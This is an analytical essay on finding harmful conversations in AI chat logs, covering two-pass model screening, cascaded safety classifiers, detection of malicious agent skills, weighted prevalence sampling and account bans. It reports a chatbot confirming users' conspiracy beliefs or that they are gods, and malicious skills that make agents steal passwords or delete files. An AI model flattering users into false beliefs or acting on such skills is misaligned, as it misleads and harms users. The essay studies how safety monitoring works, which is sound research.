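In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues analysed a random sample of 1,499,397 consumer conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. They looked for "disempowerment potential". They call it potential because a transcript rarely reveals what the user went on to believe or do. They define three forms. In reality distortion, the assistant could leave a user with false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that government agents are following them. In value judgment distortion, users let the assistant decide what is right or wrong, such as whether a spouse is a bad person. In action distortion, they hand over personal decisions, for example by sending a partner messages exactly as the assistant wrote them.

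The researchers also rated four conditions that might make these harms more likely: treating the assistant as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as being in a crisis. Their analysis had four stages:

1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, screened every conversation and discarded those with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work. It kept 110,233 of them, or 7.35%.
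2. Claude Opus 4.5, a larger and more expensive model, rated the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the seven scales.
3. Opus wrote short structured descriptions of the relevant behaviour.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model summarised each group, using illustrative quotations that were not verbatim.

The first two stages correspond to the two passes of a systematic review, and the last two correspond to the reviewers' summary of the included studies. The instructions for the second stage serve as eligibility criteria. On the reality distortion scale, for example, fiction and knowing role-play don't count, and confirming a belief outright is worse than failing to challenge it. The main difference from a systematic review is that no person read the transcripts in either pass, which protected users' privacy.

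Opus rated about 1,140 conversations, or 0.076% of the total, as severe for reality distortion potential. The severe forms of the other two distortions were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability. These shares are small, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

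Screening made these cases much easier to find. Severe reality distortion potential was present in 0.076% of the log but in about 1% of the conversations Haiku kept. The screen could discard so much because the harm clustered by topic. Software development made up around 40% of the traffic, and under 1% of those conversations had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. A screen for harms that arise during ordinary technical work, such as an agent deleting the wrong files, couldn't discard technical conversations so readily.

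Because the search was so large, the researchers could also describe the harm in detail. They sorted about 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential into 132 groups. In one group, the assistant told users over dozens of exchanges that technical glitches and coincidences proved a conspiracy against them. In another, it confirmed that users were prophets or gods. Across the groups, the assistant distorted reality more often by agreeing with what users already believed than by inventing falsehoods. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would have contained about 48 at the moderate or severe level, too few to reveal most of these patterns.

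### What the screen lost

To check the second pass, a person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales, giving 350 ratings. Opus chose exactly the same level in 74.29% of them and came within one level in 96.29%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale a model that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". An error of one level can also change whether a conversation counts as severe, which affects the published rates.

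Sharma and colleagues checked the first pass, done by Haiku, on 5,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They also ran Opus on all 5,000 to see how it rated the conversations that Haiku discarded. Haiku discarded 78.4% of the total, including 12.07% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so its recall for those conversations was about 88%. It discarded a larger share of mild cases than of moderate and severe ones, which is preferable for a screen.

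The 88% is recall measured against Opus's ratings in the second pass. It therefore leaves out harmful conversations that both models overlooked, and it counts as misses any harmless ones that Haiku rightly discarded but Opus overrated. The two models come from the same company and may well overlook some of the same harmful conversations, in which case the screen's true recall is lower.

The figure also comes from conversations with user feedback, which differ from ordinary traffic. Haiku kept 21.6% of them but only 7.35% of the random traffic. The researchers note that people may be more likely to rate a conversation that went notably well or badly. If harm is more blatant in rated conversations, the screen would have found it more easily there than in ordinary traffic. Harm could also be less blatant there, and a test on feedback data can't show which is true.

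How much the losses matter depends on what the log is for. If the screen lost 12.07% of the severe reality distortion cases in the random traffic, the true rate would be about 0.086% instead of 0.076%, which hardly changes the estimate of how common the problem is. But the screen would also have discarded about 156 severe cases in a single week's sample, which is a serious failure if the aim is to find the people involved.

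Sharma and colleagues designed the screen to exclude conversations in which users showed malicious intent, reasoning that an assistant shouldn't empower such users. Some of the 12.07% may be these deliberate exclusions, since Opus rated all 5,000 conversations. Like a reviewer's eligibility criteria, a screen suits the question it was written for. Excluding malicious users makes sense in a study of users' autonomy, but a company that reused the screen to look for instructions on making poisons would discard many of the conversations it most wanted to see.

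### What a cascade saves

Engineers call it a *cascade* when a cheap classifier decides which items a more expensive one will read. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, a 2025 post from Anthropic, write the average cost per item as

*C* = *C*₁ + *f* × *C*₂,

where *C*₁ is the cost of the first pass, *C*₂ the cost of the second, and *f* the share of harmless items that the first pass sends on. They leave out the cost of rereading harmful items because these are so rare.

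By this formula, if the first model costs a quarter as much as the second and sends on 10% of the items, the cascade costs 35% of what it would cost to run the second model on everything. Sending on fewer items could never bring the cost below 25%, because the first model has to read every item. If the first model costs a thousandth as much as the second and still sends on 10%, the total falls to about 10%, nearly all of it for the second pass.

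A *linear probe* can screen text with little extra computing because the main model has already done almost all of it. A language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers, and a probe computes a score from a weighted sum of them. Cunningham and colleagues tested probes and other classifiers on prompts asking for help with biological weapons. The best cascades used either a probe or a copy of the main model's last layer, retrained for the task, as the first pass. These cascades cut the computation required by more than a factor of ten without significantly reducing performance.

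Some cascades did slightly better than the large classifier alone, because the first pass removed harmless prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged. This can only happen when the two make different mistakes. The researchers didn't test the cascades against people trying to fool them, so the results are better evidence about ordinary traffic than about determined misuse.

Anthropic has since tried cascades on live traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that monitor conversations as they happen and stop replies that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The running costs work the same way, although these classifiers don't search a stored log.

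| Design | Share sent to the second pass | Cost compared with a single classifier | Share of traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier reads everything | None | 1 | 0.038% |
| Small model, then a larger one | About 10% | About 1/5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger model | About 5.5% | About 1/40 | 0.050% |

Only part of these savings came from the cascade. The two-model design was 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier, but switching to a newer model for the second pass would have cut the cost threefold by itself, so the cascade saved roughly another factor of two. The first model cost about a third as much to run as the second, but it read all the traffic and so accounted for about 77% of the total cost. Replacing it with a probe removed most of that cost and made the system about eight times cheaper still.

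The last row of the table also shows why frequent false alarms are acceptable in a first pass. The probe sent on about one exchange in 18, but the system refused fewer than one in a hundred of those. If the probe had refused replies by itself at the same threshold, the service would have been close to unusable.

In the design with two models, Cunningham and colleagues protected recall by setting the first threshold to flag the vast majority of known harmful examples from their own tests. They limited false alarms by setting the second threshold so that, used alone, it would flag only 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with OpenAI's models.

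Probes may also make the second pass less likely to repeat the first pass's mistakes. On a set of attempts to obtain weapons information, the scores of a probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. The final system averages the two scores for each exchange it escalates, so it also keeps the evidence from the first pass. But a probe needs the model's internal numbers. A company could store the probe's scores as conversations happen, while an outside researcher with only the text of a log would have to use a separate model.

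### Setting a threshold for high recall

The case for screening widely depends on whether a team can adjust its screen to catch nearly all harmful logs with a manageable amount of work. A study from October 2026 tested this on "skills", files of instructions that people download to teach an AI agent a new task. A malicious skill might make the agent steal passwords. Screening skills is similar to screening conversation logs because harmful and harmless examples of both can look much alike.

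Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, trained a small model to score each skill between 0 and 1. They chose the highest threshold that still caught at least 99% of the 750 malicious skills in a labelled set of 974 held out of training. They then applied the same threshold to 1,947 new skills. Over five training runs, the model caught 98.7% to 99.1% of the malicious skills and wrongly flagged 20.1% to 23.9% of the harmless ones.

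At the ordinary threshold of 0.5, the same model caught 95.6% of the malicious skills and flagged 3.3% of the harmless ones. Catching about three more of every hundred malicious skills therefore multiplied the false alarms by more than six.

A team needs many known harmful examples to set such a threshold, because the threshold depends on the few that score lowest. Even with 1,500 malicious skills in the test set, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate at 99% recall ran from 13.5% to 37.0%.

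The scores must also be fine-grained. Huang and colleagues asked several language models to judge the same skills and state the probability that each was malicious. The table compares some of these judges with the trained model.

| Classifier | Recall at 0.5 | False positive rate at 0.5 | False positive rate at 99% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillScreen | 95.6% | 3.3% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.1% | 0.7% | 91.1% |
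| GPT-5.5, shown eight examples | 87.9% | 2.5% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 71.1% | 1.3% | 86.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 65.9% | 2.9% | 92.6% |

The judges raise few false alarms at the ordinary threshold, but they have no usable threshold at 99% recall. Each judge gave only 13 to 60 distinct probabilities across the 1,947 skills, so many skills had the same score. Lowering the threshold enough to catch the last few malicious skills also flags every harmless skill that shares their score. At the highest threshold that reached 99% recall, the judges flagged 87% to 100% of the harmless skills.

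Huang and colleagues suggest that a team could get finer scores by asking a judge repeatedly, or by using the model's probability for each possible answer. Finer scores might not be enough. When they lowered the recall target to 95.6%, GPT-5.5 still wrongly flagged 34.7% of the harmless skills, against 2% to 4% for SkillScreen. It therefore also seems to rank some malicious skills as quite harmless. Not every judge has this problem on every task, since Kataoka and colleagues got high recall from Gemini 3.8 Flash on medical abstracts just by lowering its cut-off.

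The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues trained the model on some collections of skills and tested it on others. Recall stayed at 98.9% to 99.6%, but the model wrongly flagged 56% to 64% of the harmless skills, far more than the 8% to 11% expected from the validation data. Ninety of the harmless skills came from the same template as malicious ones and differed only in their commands. For instance, one checked free disk space where the malicious version deleted files. SkillScreen flagged all ninety, while GPT-5.5 flagged none. Similarly, if a company launched a new product, recall on its log could hold steady while many unfamiliar harmless conversations were sent to the second pass.

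When harm is rare, a screen with a false positive rate above 20% flags mostly harmless items. If 1% of skills were malicious, only 4.5% of the skills SkillScreen flagged would be malicious. In Case B, where 1,000 of a million transcripts are harmful, a screen with the same error rates would flag more than 200,000 harmless transcripts, and only about 0.5% of all flagged transcripts would be harmful. No team of experts could read that many, so the second pass would also need to use a model.

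Huang and colleagues tried this by having GPT-5.5 check every skill that SkillScreen flagged. The false positive rate fell to 0.6%, but recall fell from 98.9% to 71.8%, almost exactly what GPT-5.5 achieved alone, so the second pass lost most of the recall gained by screening widely. Screening widely helps only if the second reader can recognise the harm it receives, and a reader that rarely raises false alarms may be the wrong choice.

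### Twelve known cases

Many teams have far fewer examples to start from. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) searched 11,429 WildChat conversations about Python programming for users who misunderstood what the chatbot could do, such as those who asked it to read a web page when it had no internet access. These misconceptions aren't harms, but finding them posed the same difficulty. In an earlier random sample of 500 conversations, the researchers had found only 50 that seemed to contain one.

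The researchers defined eight types of misconception and wrote a deliberately permissive screening prompt for each. Running all eight prompts over the whole collection with Claude Opus 4.7 would have cost about $2,000, so they looked for a cheaper model. They tested candidates on 12 conversations that they agreed were clear examples, one or two of each type. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, found all 12 in each of ten runs, and they used it to screen the collection.

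Finding all 12 test cases does not show that a screen has near-perfect recall. As in the target method, if the 12 are a random sample, a screen with recall *R* has an *R*¹² chance of finding them all. That chance is 54% for a screen with 95% recall and 28% for one with 90% recall. It is still about 5% at 78% recall, so a perfect result rules out only a recall below about 78%, at 95% confidence. For a single type of misconception with two examples, finding both rules out only a recall below about 22%. To show with the same confidence that recall is at least 99%, a team would need 299 test cases and no misses.

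The ten repeated runs don't add to the sample, because they used the same 12 conversations. They show that the model handled those 12 consistently, though its other flags varied from run to run.

Even 78% is too high, because the 12 cases weren't a random sample. O'Brien and colleagues had picked clear examples, which are presumably easier to find than the average case. They acknowledge that they had also used the same 12 cases to improve their prompts. The prompts quoted phrases from the test conversations, but the researchers checked that paraphrasing those phrases didn't change the perfect score. They also acknowledge that they can't know exactly how many real cases the screening missed.

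Some of those losses may have come from a second round of screening. The first model flagged 1,712 conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reread them and kept 957. When the researchers later tested Sonnet on applying the final labels, it missed 11 of the 23 labels that most of the human readers had chosen. The prompts for the two steps were different, so Sonnet may have done better as a screener, but the result is a reason to doubt that it discarded only false alarms.

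People then checked the remaining conversations. After they removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 were left, and 450 of these contained at least one misconception. A precision of about 60% is very good for material this rare. But if the first screen's recall was 78%, it discarded about 127 more conversations that the later steps would have confirmed. The 12 test cases were enough to show that the cheap model could do the task at all. To estimate how much it missed, someone would have to read a control sample of the 9,717 conversations it discarded.

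## The case for sampling logs instead of searching for every harmful output

If a company changes its chatbot to stop it from encouraging self-harm, it can check whether the change worked by judging random samples of transcripts from before and after the change, without searching for every harmful one.

Suppose the log before the change is the one in Case B, with 1,000 harmful transcripts in a million. A random sample of 100,000 would include about 100 of them, giving an estimated prevalence of 0.1% with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points. If the change halved the harm, the second sample would include about 50, and chance alone would almost never produce a drop that large. Samples of 10,000 would include about ten before the change and five after, which is too few to tell whether harm had fallen. The margin of error depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the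 size of the log, so a sample of 100,000 would work equally well for a log of a billion transcripts.

Searching the whole log also produces a count of harmful transcripts, but that count depends on the search method. The two passes in Case B end with about 1,355 flagged transcripts, 855 of them harmful, when the true number of harmful transcripts is 1,000. If the team retrained its screen a month later, the count could change even if the amount of harm did not. User complaints are also a poor guide. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) found that the prevalence of harmful posts on Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, correlated only weakly with confirmed reports.

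Dobi and colleagues use sampling alongside enforcement, so the argument for sampling instead of searching goes further than their work does. Their method is still the best answer to the objection that people who read a random sample spend nearly all their time on harmless material.

### Drawing likely harm more often

Pinterest measures the share of views, on a given day, that went to posts violating a policy. A post that a million people saw therefore counts far more than one that a single person saw. The procedure has five steps:

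1. A safety model gives each post a risk score *s*.
2. The software gives each post a weight *w* = *C*(*s* + ε), where *C* is the number of views and ε is a small positive constant.
3. It draws posts at random, and the chance *p* that a given draw picks a post is that post's weight divided by the sum of all the weights.
4. An LLM judge labels each drawn post, with *Y* = 1 for a violation and *Y* = 0 otherwise.
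5. The software divides each post's contribution by *p*, so a post with twice the chance of selection counts half as much.

The estimate of prevalence, with both sums running over the posts in the sample, is

Σ(*C*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ) ÷ Σ(*C*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

The constant ε gives every post some chance of selection, even if the safety model rates it harmless, whereas transcripts discarded in a first pass have no chance of being counted. For a log of private conversations, *C* is 1, and the estimate is the share of transcripts that are harmful.

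Suppose a cheap model gives a high score to 50,000 of Case B's transcripts, including 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones. The team makes each high-scoring transcript 19 times as likely to be sampled as a low-scoring one, so a sample of 10,000 contains about 5,000 from each group. Each high-scoring transcript in the sample then represents 10 in the log (50,000 / 5,000), and each low-scoring one represents 190 (950,000 / 5,000). If the team finds 95 harmful transcripts in the high-scoring half and none in the other, it estimates that the log contains 950 harmful transcripts (95 × 10), a prevalence of 0.095%.

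This design has a margin of error of about 270 harmful transcripts, compared with about 620 for a plain random sample of the same size. A plain sample would need about 53,000 transcripts to match it. But about three samples in four would include none of the 50 harmful transcripts with low scores, and finding just one of them would raise the estimate from 950 to 1,140.

Dobi and colleagues compared this method with sampling by views alone over a year of daily use. In three policy areas, it raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4. In a simulation with 300,000 posts, of which about 0.5% were violations, using the scores made the confidence interval about 46% narrower. When the researchers relied on the scores more heavily, by raising them to the fourth power, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as with the plain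 scores because a few low-scoring posts had very large weights.

The simulation also supports the claim that a sample measures trends better than a search. When the researchers made the risk scores much less accurate, the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value, while the interval became 63% wider. A company could therefore replace its scoring model without creating a false trend. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can typically detect a week-to-week change of 5% to 6.5% in a policy area's prevalence. Pinterest keeps the actual rates confidential, so outsiders can't tell how rare the harms are that it can track this precisely.

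### When the judge makes mistakes

The weights correct for how the software drew the sample, but not for wrong labels. If the judge has recall *r* and a false positive rate *f*, and the true prevalence is θ, the measured prevalence is

*rθ* + *f*(1 − θ).

When harm is rare, false positives distort a prevalence estimate far more than misses do. In Case B, a judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would give an estimate of about 0.19%, nearly double the true figure. Missing a tenth of the harmful transcripts lowers the estimate by 0.01 percentage points, while the false positives raise it by 0.1.

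A team can correct for this if people label some of the same material and so measure *r* and *f*. Solving the equation for θ gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (measured prevalence − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

Here that is (0.19% − 0.1%) / (0.9 − 0.001), or 0.1%. Dobi and colleagues select posts for human labelling by the same weighted method as the main sample. If the judge errs more often on risky or widely seen posts, a test set chosen for convenience would give the wrong error rates and therefore the wrong correction.

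The correction is only as precise as the estimate of *f*, and measuring a tiny false positive rate takes many harmless examples. Suppose people label 10,000 harmless transcripts and the judge wrongly flagged ten of them. The uncertainty in *f* alone gives the corrected prevalence a margin of about 0.07 percentage points. If those people had read 10,000 random transcripts themselves instead, the margin would have been about 0.06 percentage points.

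Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this problem is common. They had eight language models grade one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of grader and graded model. For each pair, they compared how many human labels it would take to correct the grader with how many it would take to have people check randomly chosen answers directly. Using the grader saved human labels in only 6 pairs, and in none when the questions included images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet correcting it would have taken four times as many human labels as a direct check. The study measured accuracy on exam questions, where errors are far more common than harm is in a log. But its formula gives a similar result for the judge in Case B, where correcting the judge would take about a quarter more human labels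 than direct reading.

It takes less work to have people check only the transcripts that the judge flags in the sample. In a simple random sample of 100,000 transcripts from Case B, they would check about 190. Removing the 100 or so false alarms would leave the estimate about 10% too low instead of 90% too high. Pinterest does something similar when its measured prevalence jumps. It reruns the labelling and has experts review the posts that most affect the estimate before it accepts that the change is real.

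A company that only wants to know whether harm has fallen may tolerate a steady false positive rate. If the judge's error rates stay the same, false alarms add nearly the same amount to both measurements. Halving the harm in Case B would lower the measured prevalence from 0.19% to about 0.145%. The measured drop is about a quarter instead of a half, but it is in the right direction. If the change to the chatbot also alters its style in a way that confuses the judge, the two measurements are no longer comparable.

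### Deciding what to count

The choice of definition can matter more than any of these errors. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to classify 620,699 conversations from WildChat. Prevalence was 0.21% when they counted only real people explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, but about 23 times as high, at 4.90%, when they counted any conversation that touched on mental health.

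The confidence interval around the higher figure runs from 4.84% to 4.95%, but it reflects only sampling error, and the real uncertainty is much larger. In a check against human labels on 370 conversations, the classifier had a false positive rate of 5%. At that rate, it would flag about 5% of conversations even if none were about mental health, and the Rogan–Gladen formula would put the true prevalence slightly below zero. Prevalence can't be negative, so the error rates measured on the 370 conversations probably don't hold for the broad definition across the whole collection.

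*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that analysts define their question before they count anything. The question has to name the subject, the opportunity for harm, the risk event and the timeframe. In the paper's main example, the subject is conversations between people in the United States and chatbots. The opportunity arises when a user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the risk event is that the chatbot encourages the user or fails to discourage them, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

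Reporting the number of conversations in which harm could occur, separately from the number of harmful ones, keeps an analyst from mistaking wider use for greater danger. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that such harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while all conversations in which users sought this kind of support rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The harmful share therefore fell from about 60% to a third.

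Those figures are rough. The researchers had no logs, so they combined estimates of web traffic with percentages OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, and assumed that other chatbots behaved similarly. After allowing for uncertainty, they gave their conclusion, that exposure was rising while harm per conversation was falling, a probability of only 59%. A company could answer the question far more reliably for its own chatbot by sampling its log.

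### Public conversations in place of a private log

Outside researchers seldom have access to a company's logs, but a public collection may serve as a substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), two OpenAI researchers took about 100,000 random WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 and had five newer OpenAI models each write a new final reply. An LLM judge checked the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour, such as encouraging self-harm or lying about having used a tool. They then compared the rates of bad behaviour with estimates from at least about 200,000 real ChatGPT conversations per model.

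For the three newest models, the WildChat rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average. Across all five models, 95% of the rates were within a factor of about 11. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from rare ones, because the real rates range over four orders of magnitude. The conversations also showed that GPT-5.1 alone pointlessly used web search as a calculator, at a rate similar to that in real use. But a threefold error is too large to show whether a fix has halved a problem. The same kind of judge also graded both sets of replies, so the comparison wouldn't reveal mistakes it made equally on both.

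The predictions were much worse for failures that involve tools or long tasks. In the six categories closest to such work, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. A random sample represents only the collection it comes from, and WildChat contains mostly short conversations. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages.

### Stopping once the answer is clear

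For a similar reason, systematic reviewers have begun to question whether high recall should be the goal. If a review is meant to inform a decision, reviewers can stop once further reading is unlikely to change that decision, even if they have missed most of the relevant studies. Stopping rules based on a recall target don't take the content of the documents into account.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, weigh the value of more information against the cost of reading. They take the example of someone deciding whether to file a patent, who must check whether an earlier document already describes the invention. Let *b* be the current probability that such a document exists. Let *L*₁ be the cost of wrongly filing compared with correctly holding back, and *L*₂ the cost of wrongly holding back compared with correctly filing. Learning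 the truth immediately would be worth

*V* = min[*bL*₁, (1 − *b*)*L*₂].

The searcher continues only while ρ*V* > *c*, where ρ is the chance that the next document settles the matter and *c* is the cost of reading it. Suppose *L*₁ and *L*₂ are both 0.5 and *c* is 0.001. When *b* is 0.5, *V* is 0.25, and reading on is worthwhile if ρ exceeds 0.4%. If a long fruitless search lowers *b* to 0.1, *V* falls to 0.05 and ρ has to exceed 2%.

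Fletcher and Stevenson tested the rule on 1,000 patent searches, half of which had an earlier document to find. They treated one wrong decision as being as bad as reading 500 documents. With that weighting, the searcher read 5.9 documents on average, found 8.5% of the relevant ones and made the right decision 91.8% of the time. A rule that aims at a recall target led to the right decision every time, but required reading 2,148 documents. The first rule comes out well ahead because of the weighting. If wrong decisions counted for more, the searcher would read further before stopping.

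Another experiment applied the approach to 68 questions about the accuracy of medical tests, where each study adds a little evidence. At the same balance of risks, the best version of the rule, which considers documents in batches, required 621 documents on average and gave the right decision for 88% of the questions. But for a decision-maker willing to act on weak evidence, reading the first 100 documents gave a better balance of reading effort and accuracy than the rule did.

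*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) describes two stopping rules that don't use costs. For example, a reviewer might want to know whether a medical test detects at least 75% of cases, and update the estimate after each relevant study. Under the *confidence boundary* rule, the reviewer stops when the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above or below 75%. Under *harmonic shrinkage*, the reviewer stops when every estimate so far has been on the same side of 75% and outside a margin that narrows as studies accumulate. The researchers compared both rules with older ones on 135 questions from finished reviews.

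| Stopping rule | Documents left unread | Recall | Same conclusion as with all the studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence boundary | 74% | 42% | 92.6% |
| Harmonic shrinkage | 93% | 18% | 80.7% |
| Knee method, early-stopping version | 75% | 91% | 98.1% |
| Target method, five hidden studies | 33% | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The confidence boundary results show that finding 42% of the relevant studies is often enough to reach the right conclusion. But the knee method saved just as much reading and was right more often, because the ranking had put most of the relevant studies near the top. For the test's false positive rate, the confidence boundary saved 85% of the reading, compared with 75% for the knee method, and its results agreed with the full evidence 97% of the time.

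If a company only needs to know that fewer than one transcript in a thousand is harmful, it can establish that with 95% confidence by reading about 3,000 random transcripts and finding no harm. It should fix the sample size in advance instead of testing after every transcript.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

In the copyright litigation against OpenAI, The New York Times and other publishers wanted evidence of how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. OpenAI had sampled 20 million conversations from its log and removed identifying details. It proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the publishers' work, but the publishers wanted the whole sample.

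On 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million chat logs. She noted that OpenAI had defended its earlier sampling proposals by citing a case against Anthropic in which the judge had used a standard formula for sample size. That judge had later ordered Anthropic to hand over its entire sample of 5 million records. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

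OpenAI's proposal would have made its own search the first pass, and the publishers could not have checked what that search discarded. With the full sample, each side can run its own search and estimate a rate. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI told the court in October 2026 that its expert had found 24 verbatim outputs in the 20 million conversations. At that rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200.

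The count depends heavily on the definition. Microsoft, another defendant, reported that 59,545 of 8.2 million conversations with its Copilot chatbot shared at least 16 words with the publishers' news content, according to *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). That is about 0.7%, thousands of times OpenAI's rate, although both the products and the tests differ.

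A sample can also represent only the records that still exist. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations and concealing tools for searching ChatGPT's outputs. If the deleted conversations differed from those OpenAI kept, even a random sample of the rest would be misleading. In early November, the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the main claims without a trial, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

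### The people a sample leaves out

A sample leaves most of the people affected unidentified. In Case B, a random sample of 10,000 transcripts includes about 10 of the 1,000 harmful ones and the weighted sample includes about 95, while the two-pass search finds 855.

Sampling can also miss a rare kind of harm. If a harm occurs in five of every million transcripts, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 5% chance of including an instance. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a failure has to occur about three times in 100,000 conversations for a sample of 100,000 to have a 95% chance of including it. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 3,000 such failures daily.

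The weighted design makes this problem worse for harms that nobody anticipated. If the scoring model doesn't recognise a new kind of harm, it gives those transcripts low scores, and in the Case B example low-scoring transcripts are about half as likely to be selected as in a plain random sample. For very rare violations, Dobi and colleagues draw larger samples or combine a week of results. That makes the estimated rate more precise, but a single case of detailed help with a biological weapon matters however low the rate is.

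## The case for acting only on near-certain flags

A company that finds a dangerous conversation in its log can close the user's account or call the police, and if it misreads a harmless conversation, it may do the same to someone who has done nothing wrong. In a systematic review, wrongly keeping an abstract takes up a few minutes of a reviewer's time, and the researchers who wrote it never hear about the mistake. A wrongly flagged transcript, however, can expose a private conversation to a stranger, cut a person off from a service they rely on, or bring police to their door.

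A simple rule shows how much this difference matters. Let *c* be the cost of acting on a false flag and *b* the benefit of acting on a correct one. If *P* is the probability that the flag is correct, acting is worthwhile when *Pb* exceeds (1 − *P*)*c*, or

*P* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

How sure someone should be before acting depends on how the harm of a mistake compares with the benefit of being right. If finding a relevant study is worth 49 times the trouble of reading an irrelevant one, a reviewer should keep any abstract with more than a 2% chance of being relevant. If wrongly closing an account does nine times as much harm as rightly closing one does good, a company should be at least 90% sure that an account deserves closing before it acts.

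The broad screen in Case B flags 49,950 harmless transcripts along with 950 harmful ones. If people do the second pass, they read about 53 harmless conversations for each harmful one. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, they would have to read about five million harmless ones daily. A screen for violence or self-harm also tends to flag the fears and fantasies that users would least want a stranger to read. Models could do the reading instead, as in Sharma and colleagues' study, but a company should hesitate to call the police based only on a model's judgment.

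If the company closed an account for each of the 1,355 transcripts left after the second pass, more than a third of the closures would be mistakes. For its flags to be right 99% of the time while still catching 855 harmful transcripts, the screen could raise at most eight false flags in a million transcripts. A screen that strict would probably catch far fewer harmful transcripts. If it caught 300 of the 1,000, it could raise at most three false flags, and it would miss the other 700.

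In return, the company can check whether it is keeping its promise to users by having people re-examine a random sample of its flags.

### How a flag leads to a ban or a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes what happens when ChatGPT users seem to be planning violence or breaking other rules:

1. Automated systems, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists, look for warning signs in what users write and how they behave.
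2. Trained staff read the flagged activity, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behaviour. They can dismiss the flag, find a violation or send the case for closer review.
3. If the violation warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account, bans the user's other accounts and tries to stop the user from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. Staff investigate a small number of cases that show signs of serious real-world harm, using structured criteria to assess the risk.
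5. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The process starts with a broad search and becomes stricter as the consequences become more serious. OpenAI limits what reviewers can see and requires them to keep it confidential, which reduces the harm of a false flag, although a stranger still reads the conversation. Precision also conflicts with privacy, because software may detect a worrying phrase but not the user's intent, so reviewers have to read more of the conversation to avoid punishing someone harmless.

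OpenAI has rarely taken the last step, referring a case to the police. It typically referred 15 to 30 cases a year, according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal report cited in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. Some staff reportedly wanted to refer more, while the legal team argued for users' privacy.

### What appeals reveal about precision

Anthropic reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals in the same period and reversed 42,000 bans.

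If we assume that everyone whom Anthropic wrongly banned appealed and won, dividing the reversals by all the bans suggests that 99.6% of bans were correct. If we instead assume that people who appeal are typical of everyone banned, dividing the reversals by the appeals suggests about 89%, although people who have done nothing wrong have more reason to appeal. Reviewers can also wrongly uphold or reverse a ban, and some of the appeals may concern bans from before January.

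Neither figure measures how well Anthropic recognises harmful conversations. The total includes bans for breaking Anthropic's terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region, and it gives no breakdown by reason. New reviewers could measure precision by re-examining a random sample of bans for harmful use. If about 99% of those bans were correct, a sample of 400 would estimate that share to within about one percentage point.

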